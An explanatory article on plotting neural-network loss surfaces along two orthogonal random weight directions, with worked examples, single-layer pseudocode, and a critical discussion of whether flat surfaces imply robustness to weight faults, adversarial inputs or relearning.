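# Loss surfaces over two orthogonal weight directions as a test of neural network robustness

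## What a loss surface is and what it is used to claim

A loss surface is a plot of how a trained neural network's error changes as its weights move away from their trained values along two chosen directions. The trained network is at the centre, and the height at each point is the error of the network with the weights at that point. In some plots, only one layer's weights change. Researchers first drew loss surfaces to understand why training works. Many now also use them to compare trained networks, and take a wide, smooth bowl around the centre as a sign that a network will keep performing when something disturbs it.

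### Weights, loss and curvature

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A network that recognises photographs multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. It then repeats these steps on the output, and each round is called a layer. Within a layer, there is one group of weights for each output. In a convolutional layer, which slides small pattern detectors across an image, each group is a filter. In a fully connected layer, each group is the set of weights that feeds one neuron.

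The loss, L(w), is a single number that measures how badly a network with weights w predicts the right answers, averaged over a set of examples. Training uses this number to set the weights.

*Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) uses a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two layers with one weight each, so its output is y = w₁ · w₂ · x. The network should output 1 when the input is 1, and the loss is the squared error, (1 − w₁w₂)². If both weights are 0.5, the output is 0.25 and the loss is about 0.56.

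The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. At this point both slopes are −0.75, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves every weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, both weights go to 0.575 and the loss drops to about 0.45. Repeating the step brings both weights close to 1, where the loss and the gradient are zero. Large networks use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

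Where the gradient is zero, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how fast the loss climbs as the weights move away. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. For the two volume controls at w₁ = w₂ = 1, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The curvature is 4 in the direction that turns both controls up together, and raising each weight by 0.1 increases the loss from 0 to 0.044. The curvature is 0 in the direction that turns one up and the other down, where a shift of the same length increases the loss to only 0.0001.

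A trained network is in a flat region if the loss rises little within a stated distance of its weights, and in a sharp region if it rises a lot. The rise depends on the direction, so sharpness can be measured in more than one way. Average-case sharpness, about 0.02 here, is the rise for a typical random shift of a given size. Worst-case sharpness, 0.044 here, is the rise for the most damaging shift of that size. The basin is the region around the trained weights where performance stays close to its original level.

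Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method from 2020, works on the worst case directly. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose loss is still low at the worst point nearby:

min over w of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) ]

Here δ is a shift of the weights, ‖δ‖ is its length and ρ is the radius within which SAM searches. Finding the true worst point would take too long, so each step of SAM approximates it. The algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient again there, and applies this new gradient to the original weights. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that, to a first approximation, this minimises L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖, the loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient.

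### From the landscape to a surface

The loss as a function of all the weights is the loss landscape. With two weights one can draw all of it. With millions of weights nobody can, and a loss surface is the part that fits on a page:

f(a, b) = L(w + a·d + b·e)

The vector w contains all the trained weights. The directions d and e are vectors of the same length as w, and they are usually perpendicular or nearly so. Each direction sets how much the weights change relative to one another. The numbers a and b are the coordinates on the plot's two axes and set how far the weights move along d and e. L is the loss, and f(a, b) is the height of the surface. At a = b = 0, the height is the loss of the trained network. In a single-layer surface, d and e are zero for every weight outside the chosen layer, so those weights keep their trained values.

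For the two volume controls, we could take d = (1, 0) and e = (0, 1). The surface around the trained point is then (1 − (1 + a)(1 + b))², and in this case only, the surface and the landscape are the same.

### Where the plots came from

The earliest of these plots, by Goodfellow and colleagues, showed the loss along a straight line between two sets of weights. They wanted to know whether training has to avoid obstacles. Across seven kinds of model, they found very few obstacles on the line from the untrained to the trained weights, although a convolutional network had a low barrier near the start. A line between two separately trained solutions did cross a region of higher loss. As a control, they also plotted the loss on a random plane through a trained network and found almost no variation. They included this plot as a reminder that low-dimensional plots need careful interpretation.

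Later work limited what can be concluded from these lines. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) reproduces the gentle slope for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but finds that in larger modern settings the loss stays high along the line until close to the solution. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, varied the data, the starting weights and the network's design, and found that the shape of the loss along the line does not indicate how the model's accuracy on test data changes.

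Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, extended loss plots from lines to two dimensions by interpolating between three or four sets of weights at once. They wanted to see which solutions different training algorithms reach. They started several algorithms from the same initial weights, and in every pair they compared, a region of high loss separated the two end points on the plotted plane. The resulting networks were about equally accurate but gave different labels to roughly 8% of the images. Im and colleagues also measured the plotted basins and found that, for two image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the algorithm Adam ended in wider basins than SGD. Accuracy on validation data did not differ between the algorithms.

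The form now in general use comes from Li, Xu and colleagues' *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017). They centred their main plot on one trained network and drew both directions at random, giving the kind of plane that Goodfellow and colleagues had used as a control. They also rescaled each direction filter by filter to match the size of the trained weights, a step called filter normalisation. They wanted to know why training succeeds on such complicated functions and why the solutions it finds work on new data.

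"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" plotted the loss surfaces of networks with and without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. As the number of layers grew, the surface turned from nearly convex to chaotic in networks without skip connections but stayed smooth in networks with them. SGD could not train a 156-layer network that had no skip connections. Among the networks that did train, those with visually flatter surfaces consistently made fewer errors on test images.

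Researchers began using loss landscapes to predict how a trained network copes with a disturbance only after this early work, which did not have that aim. By 2024 the use was common enough that *LossLens* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) listed robustness beside architecture and training dynamics among the things people study with loss landscapes. *Towards Robust Training via Gradient Diversified Backpropagation* (2025) states that a model with a smooth loss landscape often shows greater robustness and better generalisation. Similarly, SAM was first meant to improve performance on new data, and *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) recounts that researchers then adopted it as a defence against manipulated inputs and later against unwanted retraining.

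### Three disturbances, and one thing that is not a disturbance

Robustness means keeping performance under a disturbance, so a claim of robustness is vague unless it specifies the disturbance. Researchers have used smooth loss surfaces to infer robustness to at least three kinds of disturbance.

Damage to the weights is the kind of disturbance closest to what the plot shows. For instance, a memory fault can flip a bit in a stored weight while leaving the data unchanged. *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* (2020) is an early example of inferring robustness from a loss surface. It compares a new training method with the standard one by shifting the parameters along two random vectors. Under the new method, test error rises more slowly and smoothly with distance, which the paper takes as evidence of "better robustness to perturbations". *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience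 to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) studies bit errors specifically and compares loss surfaces of individual convolutional layers.

Altering an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, does not change the network's weights. The alteration is often small and chosen to cause a mistake. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on such manipulated inputs. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) brought weight-space plots into this field. Their vertical axis shows the loss on manipulated inputs, while the horizontal axes still show shifts in the weights. *ROSE* (2022), on fine-tuning language models, states the inference from flatness to robustness most plainly: "flatter and wider optima correlate well with better robustness". It plots the loss along two random directions in weight space and credits the flatter result with better resistance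 to adversarial inputs.

Further training also moves the weights, but the training algorithm and its new objective determine the direction. Developers sometimes make a language model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by adjusting its weights, and Fan and colleagues study attackers who hold those weights and try to train the knowledge back in. In one demonstration, they removed hazardous biological knowledge from the model Zephyr-7B-beta, and the harmful answers returned after a single pass of training on as few as 20 to 60 examples of the removed material. They write the attack as a search for a shift δ from the unlearned weights w that makes the relearning loss low at w + δ, so the attacked model is a point in the same weight space that a loss surface cuts through. They contrast this with adversarial training, where the attacker changes the input, and argue that smoothing the loss around the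 unlearned weights makes the attack harder.

Generalisation is separate from all three. It is performance on new data of the same kind as the training data, with undamaged weights, unaltered inputs and no further training. In a typical comparison reported by Li and colleagues, two 56-layer networks, trained alike except for the number of examples in each training step, misclassified 5.89% and 10.59% of the test images. One cannot tell from this gap in generalisation alone which network would lose more accuracy after a memory fault.

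### The inference from smooth to robust

Suppose someone plots two trained networks over the same range of a and b. At the edge of the plot the loss of network A has gone from 0.1 to 0.3, and that of network B from 0.1 to 2. To get from there to the claim that A is the more robust network takes three premises, which papers seldom write out:

1. The plotted plane represents the neighbourhood that matters.
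2. Equal distances on two plots mean equal disturbances.
3. The disturbance the model will meet resembles the shifts plotted.

Therefore the model with the smoother surface is more robust.

Premise 1 concerns the weight settings outside the plotted plane. The plane has two dimensions and the landscape may have millions, so the loss on the plane must be representative of the loss at all the other weight settings a disturbance could reach. If the directions change only one layer, that layer must also be representative of the rest of the network.

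Premise 2 requires that a step along an axis, such as from a = 0 to a = 0.5, mean as much for network A as for network B, even if A's weights are ten times as large. Filter normalisation is meant to ensure this.

Premise 3 links the plot to a real disturbance, and what it requires depends on which one. For damaged weights, hardware faults must change the weights in roughly the same way, and by roughly as much, as steps along d and e do. For further training, the path the weights take under the new objective must resemble a step along those directions. Altered inputs leave the weights unchanged, so the premise must be that a network that tolerates a shift in its weights also tolerates a change in its inputs.

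## How to compute the surface for one layer

Whether the three premises hold for a particular plot depends on which weights we move, how far we move them, and which examples we use to measure the loss. Computing the surface only requires running the network forward many times with slightly different weights, without computing gradients.

### The algorithm

1. Choose a layer and save a copy of its trained weights, W₀.
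2. Choose a sample of examples and use this same sample at every grid point.
3. Draw a random direction d, with one entry for each weight in the layer. The entries usually come from a normal distribution with mean zero.
4. Draw a second direction e in the same way and make it perpendicular to d. The Gram-Schmidt method does this by subtracting from e the part that points along d.
5. Set the length of each direction, for example to 1.
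6. Choose a grid of values for the coefficients a and b, and at each grid point set the layer's weights to W₀ + a·d + b·e.
7. Run the network on the sample and record the loss.
8. After the last grid point, put W₀ back.

In pseudocode:

```
W0   = copy(layer.weights)
X, y = fixed sample of examples and labels

d = random_normal(shape of W0)
e = random_normal(shape of W0)
d = d / norm(d)
e = e - dot(d, e) * d        # Gram-Schmidt
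e = e / norm(e)

for a in grid:
    for b in grid:
        layer.weights = W0 + a*d + b*e
        surface[a, b] = loss(network(X), y)

layer.weights = W0
```

The loss has to be computed on the same batch at every grid point, because it depends on the examples as well as the weights. A new random batch at each point would make a smooth surface look rough. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fixes the batch for this reason. Its network generates animations of people handling objects, and it learns by reconstructing clean motion from motion with random noise added. The loss of such a network also depends on the noise, so the noise should be the same at every grid point too.

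The program builds each set of weights from W₀, not from the previous grid point, so rounding errors do not accumulate. As a quick check, the program can compute the loss at a = b = 0 before and after the loop. Both values should equal the loss of the trained network. If the second differs, the program has failed to restore something it changed.

For a whole network, Jung and colleagues draw noise separately for each array of weights and normalise each array before joining them into one long direction, so that no single layer dominates the change. They then apply Gram-Schmidt to the joined vectors. A single-layer surface does not need this balancing between layers, although filter normalisation can still rescale the parts of a direction within the layer. Rescaling the parts by different factors can undo the orthogonality, so anyone who adds filter normalisation should check the angle again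 afterwards.

### A layer with three weights

Suppose a layer has only three weights, and shifting them by u, v and z from their trained values raises the loss by ½(100u² + v² + z²). The curvature is then 100 along the first weight and 1 along each of the other two.

Let the first random draw be (1, 2, 2). Its length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and dividing by 3 gives d = (0.333, 0.667, 0.667).

Let the second draw be (3, 0, 0). Its dot product with d is 3 × 0.333 = 1, so the part of the draw that points along d is d itself. Subtracting d leaves (2.667, −0.667, −0.667). Dividing this vector by its length, 2.828, gives e = (0.943, −0.236, −0.236). The dot product of d and e is zero.

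The curvature along a unit direction is the sum of the three curvatures, each multiplied by the square of the matching entry. Along d it is 100 × 0.111 + 0.444 + 0.444 = 12. Along e it is 100 × 0.889 + 0.056 + 0.056 = 89. There is also a cross term, which multiplies the matching entries of d and e: 100 × 0.333 × 0.943 − 2 × 0.667 × 0.236 = 31.1. The height of the surface above its centre is therefore

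½(12a² + 89b²) + 31.1ab

| Grid point (a, b) | Shift of the weights (u, v, z) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.333, 0.667, 0.667) | 6 |
| (0, 1) | (0.943, −0.236, −0.236) | 44.5 |
| (1, 1) | (1.276, 0.431, 0.431) | 81.6 |
| (1, −1) | (−0.609, 0.902, 0.902) | 19.4 |

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the centre, but the loss rises about four times as much at the first. A full grid is needed to show this difference, because separate line plots along d and e would give only the rises of 6 and 44.5 one unit from the centre. The contours are tilted ellipses, and the steepest and flattest lines through the centre, with curvatures of 100 and 1, lie between the axes.

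Gram-Schmidt makes the directions d and e perpendicular, but shifts along them do not affect the loss independently, so the cross term is not zero.

### Lee's settings

*Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (Lee, 2024) gives an example with all its settings. The paper proposes a form of SAM that takes less compute because it perturbs only a few layers in each step, and Lee used single-layer surfaces to see which layers might need perturbing. The network was a Wide-ResNet16, a convolutional network with skip connections, trained to recognise 102 kinds of flower.

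For each of six layers, Lee created a random vector of the layer's size and a second vector orthogonal to it, and divided each by its norm. The coefficients a and b each took whole-number values from −20 to 19, giving 1,600 grid points. Lee measured the loss at every point on the same 1,024 training images, about ten per kind of flower. All six plots have the same vertical range, from 0 to 4.5, and the surfaces look very different.

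The shared vertical range lets a reader compare heights between layers and covers most of the losses that matter. If the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, a network that gives all 102 classes equal probability has a loss of ln(102), or about 4.6, so a point near the top of the plot represents a network that does little better than guessing.

The grid is slightly off-centre, reaching 20 units to one side of the trained weights and 19 to the other, so the middle of the plotted square is at (−0.5, −0.5). This hardly affects the shape, but a reader who takes the middle of the picture for the trained network will be off by half a step along each axis. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (Gabdullin, 2024) avoids this with a grid from −20 to 20, counted as steps 0 to 40, which puts the trained weights exactly at step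 20. A symmetric, evenly spaced grid needs an odd number of points per axis to include the trained weights, which are at zero. Forty evenly spaced values from −20 to 20 would skip zero.

More importantly, the distances in Lee's grid are absolute. Because d and e have length 1, a = 20 moves the layer by 20 units whether its weights have a norm of 5 or 500, and however many weights it has. A shift of this length changes a typical weight by about 20/√400 = 1 in a layer with 400 weights, but by about 20/√160,000 = 0.05 in a layer with 160,000. Lee's steps otherwise follow the method of Li and colleagues, but they omit filter normalisation, which would tie these distances to the size of the weights.

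### When orthogonality matters

If d and e are not perpendicular, the plot distorts distances. Suppose we had skipped Gram-Schmidt in the three-weight example and had only divided the second draw by its length, which gives (1, 0, 0). The cosine of the angle between the directions would be 0.333. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) would still be equally far from the centre of the plot, but their distances from the centre in weight space would be 1.63 and 1.15.

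For random draws in a large layer, this distortion is tiny even without Gram-Schmidt. As Li and colleagues note, the expected cosine between two normal random vectors with n entries, ignoring sign, is roughly √(2/(πn)). Here n is the number of weights in the chosen layer, not the whole network. A convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights, which gives a cosine of about 0.004 and an angle within a quarter of a degree of a right angle. The first layer of an image network may have only a few hundred weights. With 432 weights, the expected cosine is 0.04 and the angle is about two degrees from a right angle.

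In *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Li and Zhan (2024) measured the angles between 100 random directions and directions in which the loss falls, using a small network with about 395,000 weights. The angles were all between about 89.75 and 90.25 degrees.

The formula assumes the entries have mean zero. Gabdullin mentions that researchers also draw them from a uniform distribution. If that distribution runs from 0 to 1, every entry is positive and the two directions have a cosine of about 0.75, however many weights there are. Gram-Schmidt would make the directions perpendicular, but the first would still raise every weight in the layer, which is an unusual kind of shift. Centring the distribution on zero removes both problems.

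Deliberately chosen directions, such as the lines from the trained weights to two other versions of the network, may not be close to orthogonal. Two late versions from the same training run can lie in much the same direction, and without Gram-Schmidt both axes of the plot would show nearly the same line. Eigenvectors of the Hessian are already orthogonal, so they don't need this step.

### Which data, and in which mode

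Both Lee and Li et al. compute their surfaces on training data. Training lowers the loss on these examples, so the trained weights usually sit close to the lowest point of the surface. On test data, the loss at the centre is usually higher and its gradient need not be zero, so the surface may tilt there and its lowest point may lie to one side. The gap between training and test performance can be large. One of Li et al.'s 56-layer networks misclassified 5.89% of test images but only 0.05% of training images. Test data are better for claims about how a disturbed network performs in use, and a second surface on training data helps separate the effect of the disturbance from errors the network was already making. The program can also record accuracy at each grid point with almost no extra computation, because the same forward pass provides it.

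How batch normalisation is handled can determine whether the surface is readable. Many convolutional networks have a batch-normalisation layer after each convolutional layer. This layer subtracts a mean from each channel's outputs, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. In training mode, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch. In evaluation mode, which deployed networks use, they are averages stored during training.

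Suppose a shift of the weights makes one channel's outputs ten times as large. In evaluation mode, the batch-normalisation layer still divides by the old standard deviation, so the next layer receives inputs ten times too large. If the program recomputes the statistics, the layer divides by a standard deviation that is also ten times as large, and the change cancels out. The same shift can therefore look harmful or harmless depending on whether the program recomputes the statistics.

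Batch normalisation requires two decisions. The first is whether to change the learned scale and offset, which Li and colleagues leave at their trained values. In a single-layer surface, these stay fixed automatically unless the chosen layer is itself a batch-normalisation layer. The second is whether to recompute the stored statistics at each point. Li, Li and Zhan do this with an additional forward pass over the data, and they also show curves computed with the old statistics. In both cases the loss generally rose on both sides of the trained weights.

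Gabdullin found a much larger effect. In evaluation mode, the loss of a ResNet along random directions grew so large that the plot contained no useful information, which Gabdullin calls "value explosion". In training mode, the same kind of network gave an ordinary surface. Leaving the learned batch-normalisation parameters unshifted did not help. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how far the weights are moved. By default, Li, Li and Zhan scale a direction to the norm of the whole model and move the weights by at most that length. Gabdullin uses coefficients up to 20, which with filter-normalised directions moves each filter by up to 20 times its own norm.

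But outdated statistics cannot explain every explosion. Gabdullin also tested LeNet, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, and the loss exploded in both modes under most ways of scaling the directions. For a MobileNet and a vision transformer, the loss did not explode in either mode.

Gabdullin recommends training mode as the most robust option and argues that the explosion is a by-product of altering the weights, which does not happen when a network is only given new data. This argument is fair if the plot is about generalisation but much weaker if it is about damaged weights, because the alteration is then the disturbance being studied. A deployed network with a memory fault keeps its stored statistics, so recomputing them at each grid point repairs the network in a way that would not happen in practice. Evaluation mode is therefore the relevant setting for damaged weights, even if it forces a smaller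 range. For further training, which often updates the statistics, recomputing them may be closer to what happens. Lee's six steps do not specify a mode, so another researcher could follow them exactly and still get a different surface.

Training mode causes two problems. In common software, forward passes in this mode overwrite the stored statistics, so the program has to restore those as well as W₀. Training mode also turns on dropout, which sets a random part of a layer's outputs to zero. The loss then changes from one run to the next even when the weights do not, and this noise makes the surface look rougher than it is. Anyone who wants batch statistics should put only the batch-normalisation layers in training mode and leave dropout off.

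### Range, resolution and random seeds

Gabdullin calls the range of a and b "somewhat arbitrary", but it can determine whether a surface looks sharp or flat. If the three-weight layer has zero loss at the centre and is plotted with Lee's grid and vertical range, the lowest grid point other than the centre has a loss of about 5. Everything except the centre is then off the top of the plot, and the surface looks like a pinhole. If a and b run from −0.1 to 0.1 instead, the highest corner reaches 0.82, and the same layer's surface looks like a shallow dish. Readers can therefore judge little about sharpness from a plot unless they know the range and can relate it to the size of the weights.

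A coarse grid can miss changes in the loss between its points. Li, Li and Zhan plotted a 56-layer network without skip connections and found a chaotic surface. When they made the range four times as wide with the same number of points, the surface looked smooth. They suggest that the larger steps may have jumped over the fluctuations. It is therefore worth recomputing part of a surface on a finer grid before calling it smooth. Li and colleagues used 51 × 51 points by default and 251 × 251 for a network whose surface had more detail.

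The vertical scale has a similar effect. Li, Li and Zhan report losses as high as 100,000 around one network without skip connections, which make the rest of the surface look flat on a linear scale. They note that the 2017 plots of such networks used a logarithmic scale, which keeps the smaller differences visible. Gabdullin instead cut some surfaces off at a loss of 100, which revealed a lopsided minimum that the full range had hidden. With either scale, it helps to draw a line at the loss of random guessing, as Li, Li and Zhan do on their curves, because the shape of the surface matters much less above that line, where the network is no longer useful.

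The surface also depends on which random directions are drawn. In the three-weight layer, the average curvature over all random directions is (100 + 1 + 1)/3 = 34, but our two directions had curvatures of 12 and 89. Large networks can be more consistent. Li and colleagues drew ten random directions for a nine-layer network and got curves of nearly the same shape. Their repeated two-dimensional plots of a 56-layer network without skip connections differed visibly, although all of them looked chaotic. Lee's procedure uses one pair of directions for each layer, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between two layers would remain with another pair. Repeating the plot with several random seeds and reporting the spread of heights at a given distance would show this.

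### Cost

Each grid point requires one forward pass over the sample. For one of Lee's layers, this is 1,600 × 1,024, or about 1.6 million images. Lee trained the network at about 604 images per second on two graphics processors. At that speed, one surface would take 45 minutes and all six would take four and a half hours. The actual time should be shorter, since training also computes gradients.

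Using the full training set takes far more computation. A 51 × 51 surface over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 requires about 130 million image evaluations, which took Li and colleagues about an hour on four graphics processors for a 56-layer network. A 251 × 251 grid has 24 times as many points, so it would take about a day. Each additional random seed requires repeating the whole computation, and recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics in a separate pass roughly doubles the total.

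The layers before the chosen one have the same weights and receive the same examples at every grid point, so their outputs don't change. The program can compute these outputs once, store them, and rerun only the chosen layer and those after it. For a layer near the output, this removes most of the computation and leaves time for a finer grid or more seeds.

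## What one layer's surface says about the whole network

People usually plot a single layer because they plan to treat some layers differently from others. They often do this in compression, where storing weights with fewer bits saves memory, but some layers are sensitive to the rounding errors and need more bits. *HAWQ* (2019) uses curvature to find these layers, and it plots the loss of each block of a 20-layer image network along that block's steepest direction. Engineers also have to decide which layers to protect from memory faults, and researchers have plotted the layers of LeNet, a small image network, under bit errors.

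Lee perturbed only two layers to save computing time. SAM slowed the flower network from 604 to 402 images per second, and limiting the perturbation to two layers raised the speed to 463.

### How much layers differ

In Lee's network, some layers near the output had much larger gradient norms (gradient lengths) than the others throughout training. Lee reports that the differences between the six single-layer surfaces match these norms. Lee made this comparison by eye, and layer size may explain some of the differences, since Lee's unit-length steps change each weight more in a small layer.

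Lee then tested whether the layers with large gradients matter more, by applying SAM to different sets of layers:

| Layers perturbed during training | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.8% |
| The two with the smallest gradient norms | 71.8% |
| Two at random | 72.5% |
| The two with the largest gradient norms | 75.4% |
| All | 74.8% |

The last two rows differ by less than the combined spread between runs, so two well-chosen layers did about as well as all of them. The steepest surfaces also became much flatter, and the gradient norm of the whole model fell below its level under full SAM. However, the layers were chosen by their gradient norms, not from the plots. The result also concerns generalisation, and establishing it required measurements on the whole network.

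The steep layers are not always near the output. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) found that curvature in GPT-2 and LLaMA language models depended on the type of weight, with no clear trend from layer to layer. Embedding weights, which turn words into vectors, had by far the lowest average curvature, and normalisation weights had by far the highest. Attention and feedforward weights were in between.

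The paper's measure is the average of the estimated curvatures in a block. As in the three-weight layer, this equals the average curvature over random directions, so it predicts the shape of a typical surface for that block near its centre. A transformer layer contains several types of block, and a surface for the whole layer would mix them, so separate plots for each type would be more informative.

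### The same layer under different shifts

A layer can be sensitive to one kind of shift and tolerate another. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) replaced the weights of one layer at a time in trained image networks, without retraining. In one test they reset the layer to its initial random values, and in the other they drew new values from the same distribution.

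In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer to its original random values was also very harmful, but resetting later layers reduced accuracy only a little. Neither the new nor the original values contain anything learned from the data, so the original values probably do less harm because the other layers trained alongside them. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not obviously predict whether resetting it would do much harm.

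Which layers are sensitive also depends on the network's design. The sensitive layers were near the input in VGG networks, which have no skip connections, but were spread out in residual networks, often at the points where the image size changes. Many of the other residual blocks tolerated even new random weights, perhaps because the skip connection carries most of the signal past them.

Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, varied the direction of the shift more systematically. They trained two fully connected networks with four layers of weights on MNIST and saved the weights after every epoch. They then added noise of varying size in three kinds of direction:

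- towards the average of the two final networks
- within the "training space", which is spanned by the 102 saved sets of weights
- perpendicular to the training space

| Weights shifted | Towards the average | Within the training space | Perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | Largest effect | Smallest effect | In between |
| First layer only | Noticeable | Strong | Strong |
| A later layer only | Almost none | Weaker with depth, almost none in the last layer | Strong |

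Moving all the layers towards the average, shown in the table's first column, does more damage than any other shift in the first row. Yet for three of the four layers, moving that layer alone by its part of the shift has almost no effect.

An ordinary single-layer plot, which uses random directions, would miss this. The training space has at most 102 dimensions, so a random direction in a layer with thousands of weights is almost entirely perpendicular to it. The plot would therefore show the case in the last column, where every layer is sensitive.

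Random directions are sometimes less harmful to a single layer than the direction towards another model. Adilova and colleagues also compared pairs of vision transformers, which are image networks built from attention layers. Shifting one layer towards the other model did much more damage than a random shift of the same length, especially in the early attention and fully connected weights. A flat surface over random directions would have been misleading for these layers.

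### Why single-layer surfaces do not add up

In Goodfellow and colleagues' two-weight network, each weight is a layer of its own. At the solution w₁ = w₂ = 1, the Hessian is

```
H = | 2  2 |
    | 2  2 |
```

The curvature along a unit direction (s, t) is 2s² + 2t² + 4st. If either layer moves alone, the curvature is 2. When both weights move by equal amounts, the 4st term raises the curvature to 4 if they move in the same direction and lowers it to 0 if they move in opposite directions.

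The same thing happens with actual losses. Raising either weight alone by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, so adding the two single-layer results predicts a loss of 0.02 when both change. But the loss is 0.044 when both weights rise by 0.1, and 0.0001 when one rises and the other falls by 0.1. The two single-layer plots don't show this difference because they are the same in both cases.

For larger networks, let u be a shift of one layer's weights and v a shift of another's. Near a point where the gradient is zero, the loss rises by about

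½ uᵀH₁₁u + ½ vᵀH₂₂v + uᵀH₁₂v

H₁₁ and H₂₂ are diagonal blocks of the Hessian, and each contains the second derivatives within one layer. H₁₂ is a cross-layer block, which describes how a shift u in one layer changes the effect of a shift v in the other. A single-layer surface sets either u or v to zero, so the term containing H₁₂ disappears, and no number of single-layer plots can recover it. In a network with 50 layers of equal size, the diagonal blocks contain only 2% of the Hessian's entries.

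Leaving out the other layers can also make the landscape look simpler than it is. With w₂ fixed, the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² is a parabola in w₁, or flat if w₂ is zero. But the full landscape has two separate valleys, with a loss of 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 1 halfway between them. Adilova and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks, which have no non-linear functions between their layers. With a squared loss, the loss is convex along any line that changes only one layer, meaning that its graph between any two points never rises above the straight segment joining them. The same argument covers planes, so every single-layer surface of such a network has no bumps, however complicated the full landscape is.

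The proof does not extend to ordinary non-linear networks, but Adilova and colleagues found something similar in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Averaging all the weights of two trained networks produced a much higher loss, while averaging any one layer did not. When they averaged more and more layers, starting from either end of the network, the loss rose once they reached the middle layers, which were harmful as a group but not individually.

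Language models gave mostly the same result. One exception was a small GPT-like model whose first and last layers shared weights, where averaging the last layer was as harmful as averaging the whole network. This is probably because shifting a shared matrix changes the model at both ends, so a plot of its loss surface does not really show the effect of a single layer.

### How strong the interactions are in practice

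If the cross-layer blocks were close to zero, single-layer surfaces could be added together to describe the whole network. According to *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), the size of a cross-layer block depends on how closely the two layers' effects on the output align. The two-weight network is an extreme case because it has one output and both weights raise it at the same rate. In a network with many outputs, two layers may affect different outputs and interact less.

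Some evidence suggests that interactions between blocks of weights are weak in classifiers. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work that found nearly block-diagonal Hessians in networks trained with cross-entropy loss, and it identifies the number of classes as a major cause in theory. But much of this work studied linear models or networks with one hidden layer, and each block in the classical analyses covers the weights of a single neuron, not a whole layer. *Better Hessians Matter* warns that the findings may not extend to deeper networks.

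Measurements on large language models suggest the opposite. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) used the true Hessian instead of an approximation. They report that leaving out the cross-layer blocks can cause relative errors of order one, about as large as the quantity being estimated, even in mid-sized language models.

Compression provides a more practical test, because many methods estimate the damage from compressing each layer separately and add up the results. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Deep Vision Models with Integer Quadratic Programming* (2023) gives an example from an image network where this approach picks the wrong pair of layers to compress. Layers 12 and 19 have the lowest sum, 0.115 + 0.140 = 0.255, but another pair is better when interactions between layers are included. Testing every combination would avoid the mistake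 but take about 34 billion measurements for a 34-layer network with two precision levels.

Yoshida and Ichikawa (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity*, tested a correction that needs less computation on Llama and Qwen language models. They first chose the precision of each weight matrix by adding up separate error estimates. They then used estimated interactions between neighbouring layers to pick swaps of precision between matrices, and kept the swaps that reduced the loss of the whole model.

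For Llama-3-8B at an average of 2.25 bits per weight, the correction lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 35.8 to 22.4. At 4 bits, perplexity only fell from 5.86 to 5.85, but the uncompressed model scores 5.49, so there was little left to gain. The correction did not always help, and it made Llama-2-7B slightly worse at 2.25 bits. Some of the gain comes from testing swaps on the whole model, since the search still helped, though less, when Yoshida and Ichikawa picked the swaps without the interaction estimates.

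The resetting experiments show what can happen with much larger shifts. In a 152-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that resetting one typical residual block raised the error rate only from 8.5% to 8.7% on average. The network performed poorly when they reset all of these blocks together but much better when they reset only about half, so the result depended on which layers they combined.

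### Which claims need the whole network

A single-layer surface directly shows how the loss responds to shifts of the kind and size plotted in that layer's weights, while the other weights stay fixed. This can be enough to decide which layer to protect first if faults are likely to hit one layer at a time.

If the surface for one layer is steep, the whole network is sensitive to at least that shift, because moving one layer is one way of moving the network. Flat surfaces are weaker evidence that the network is robust. At a minimum of the loss, the network's largest curvature is at least that of any single layer, and it can be as large as the sum of the layers' largest curvatures, as it is in the two-weight network. Fifty layers that each have a curvature of at most 2 could therefore have a joint curvature of up to 100. Even calculating this limit requires the steepest direction in each layer,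 which two random directions are unlikely to find.

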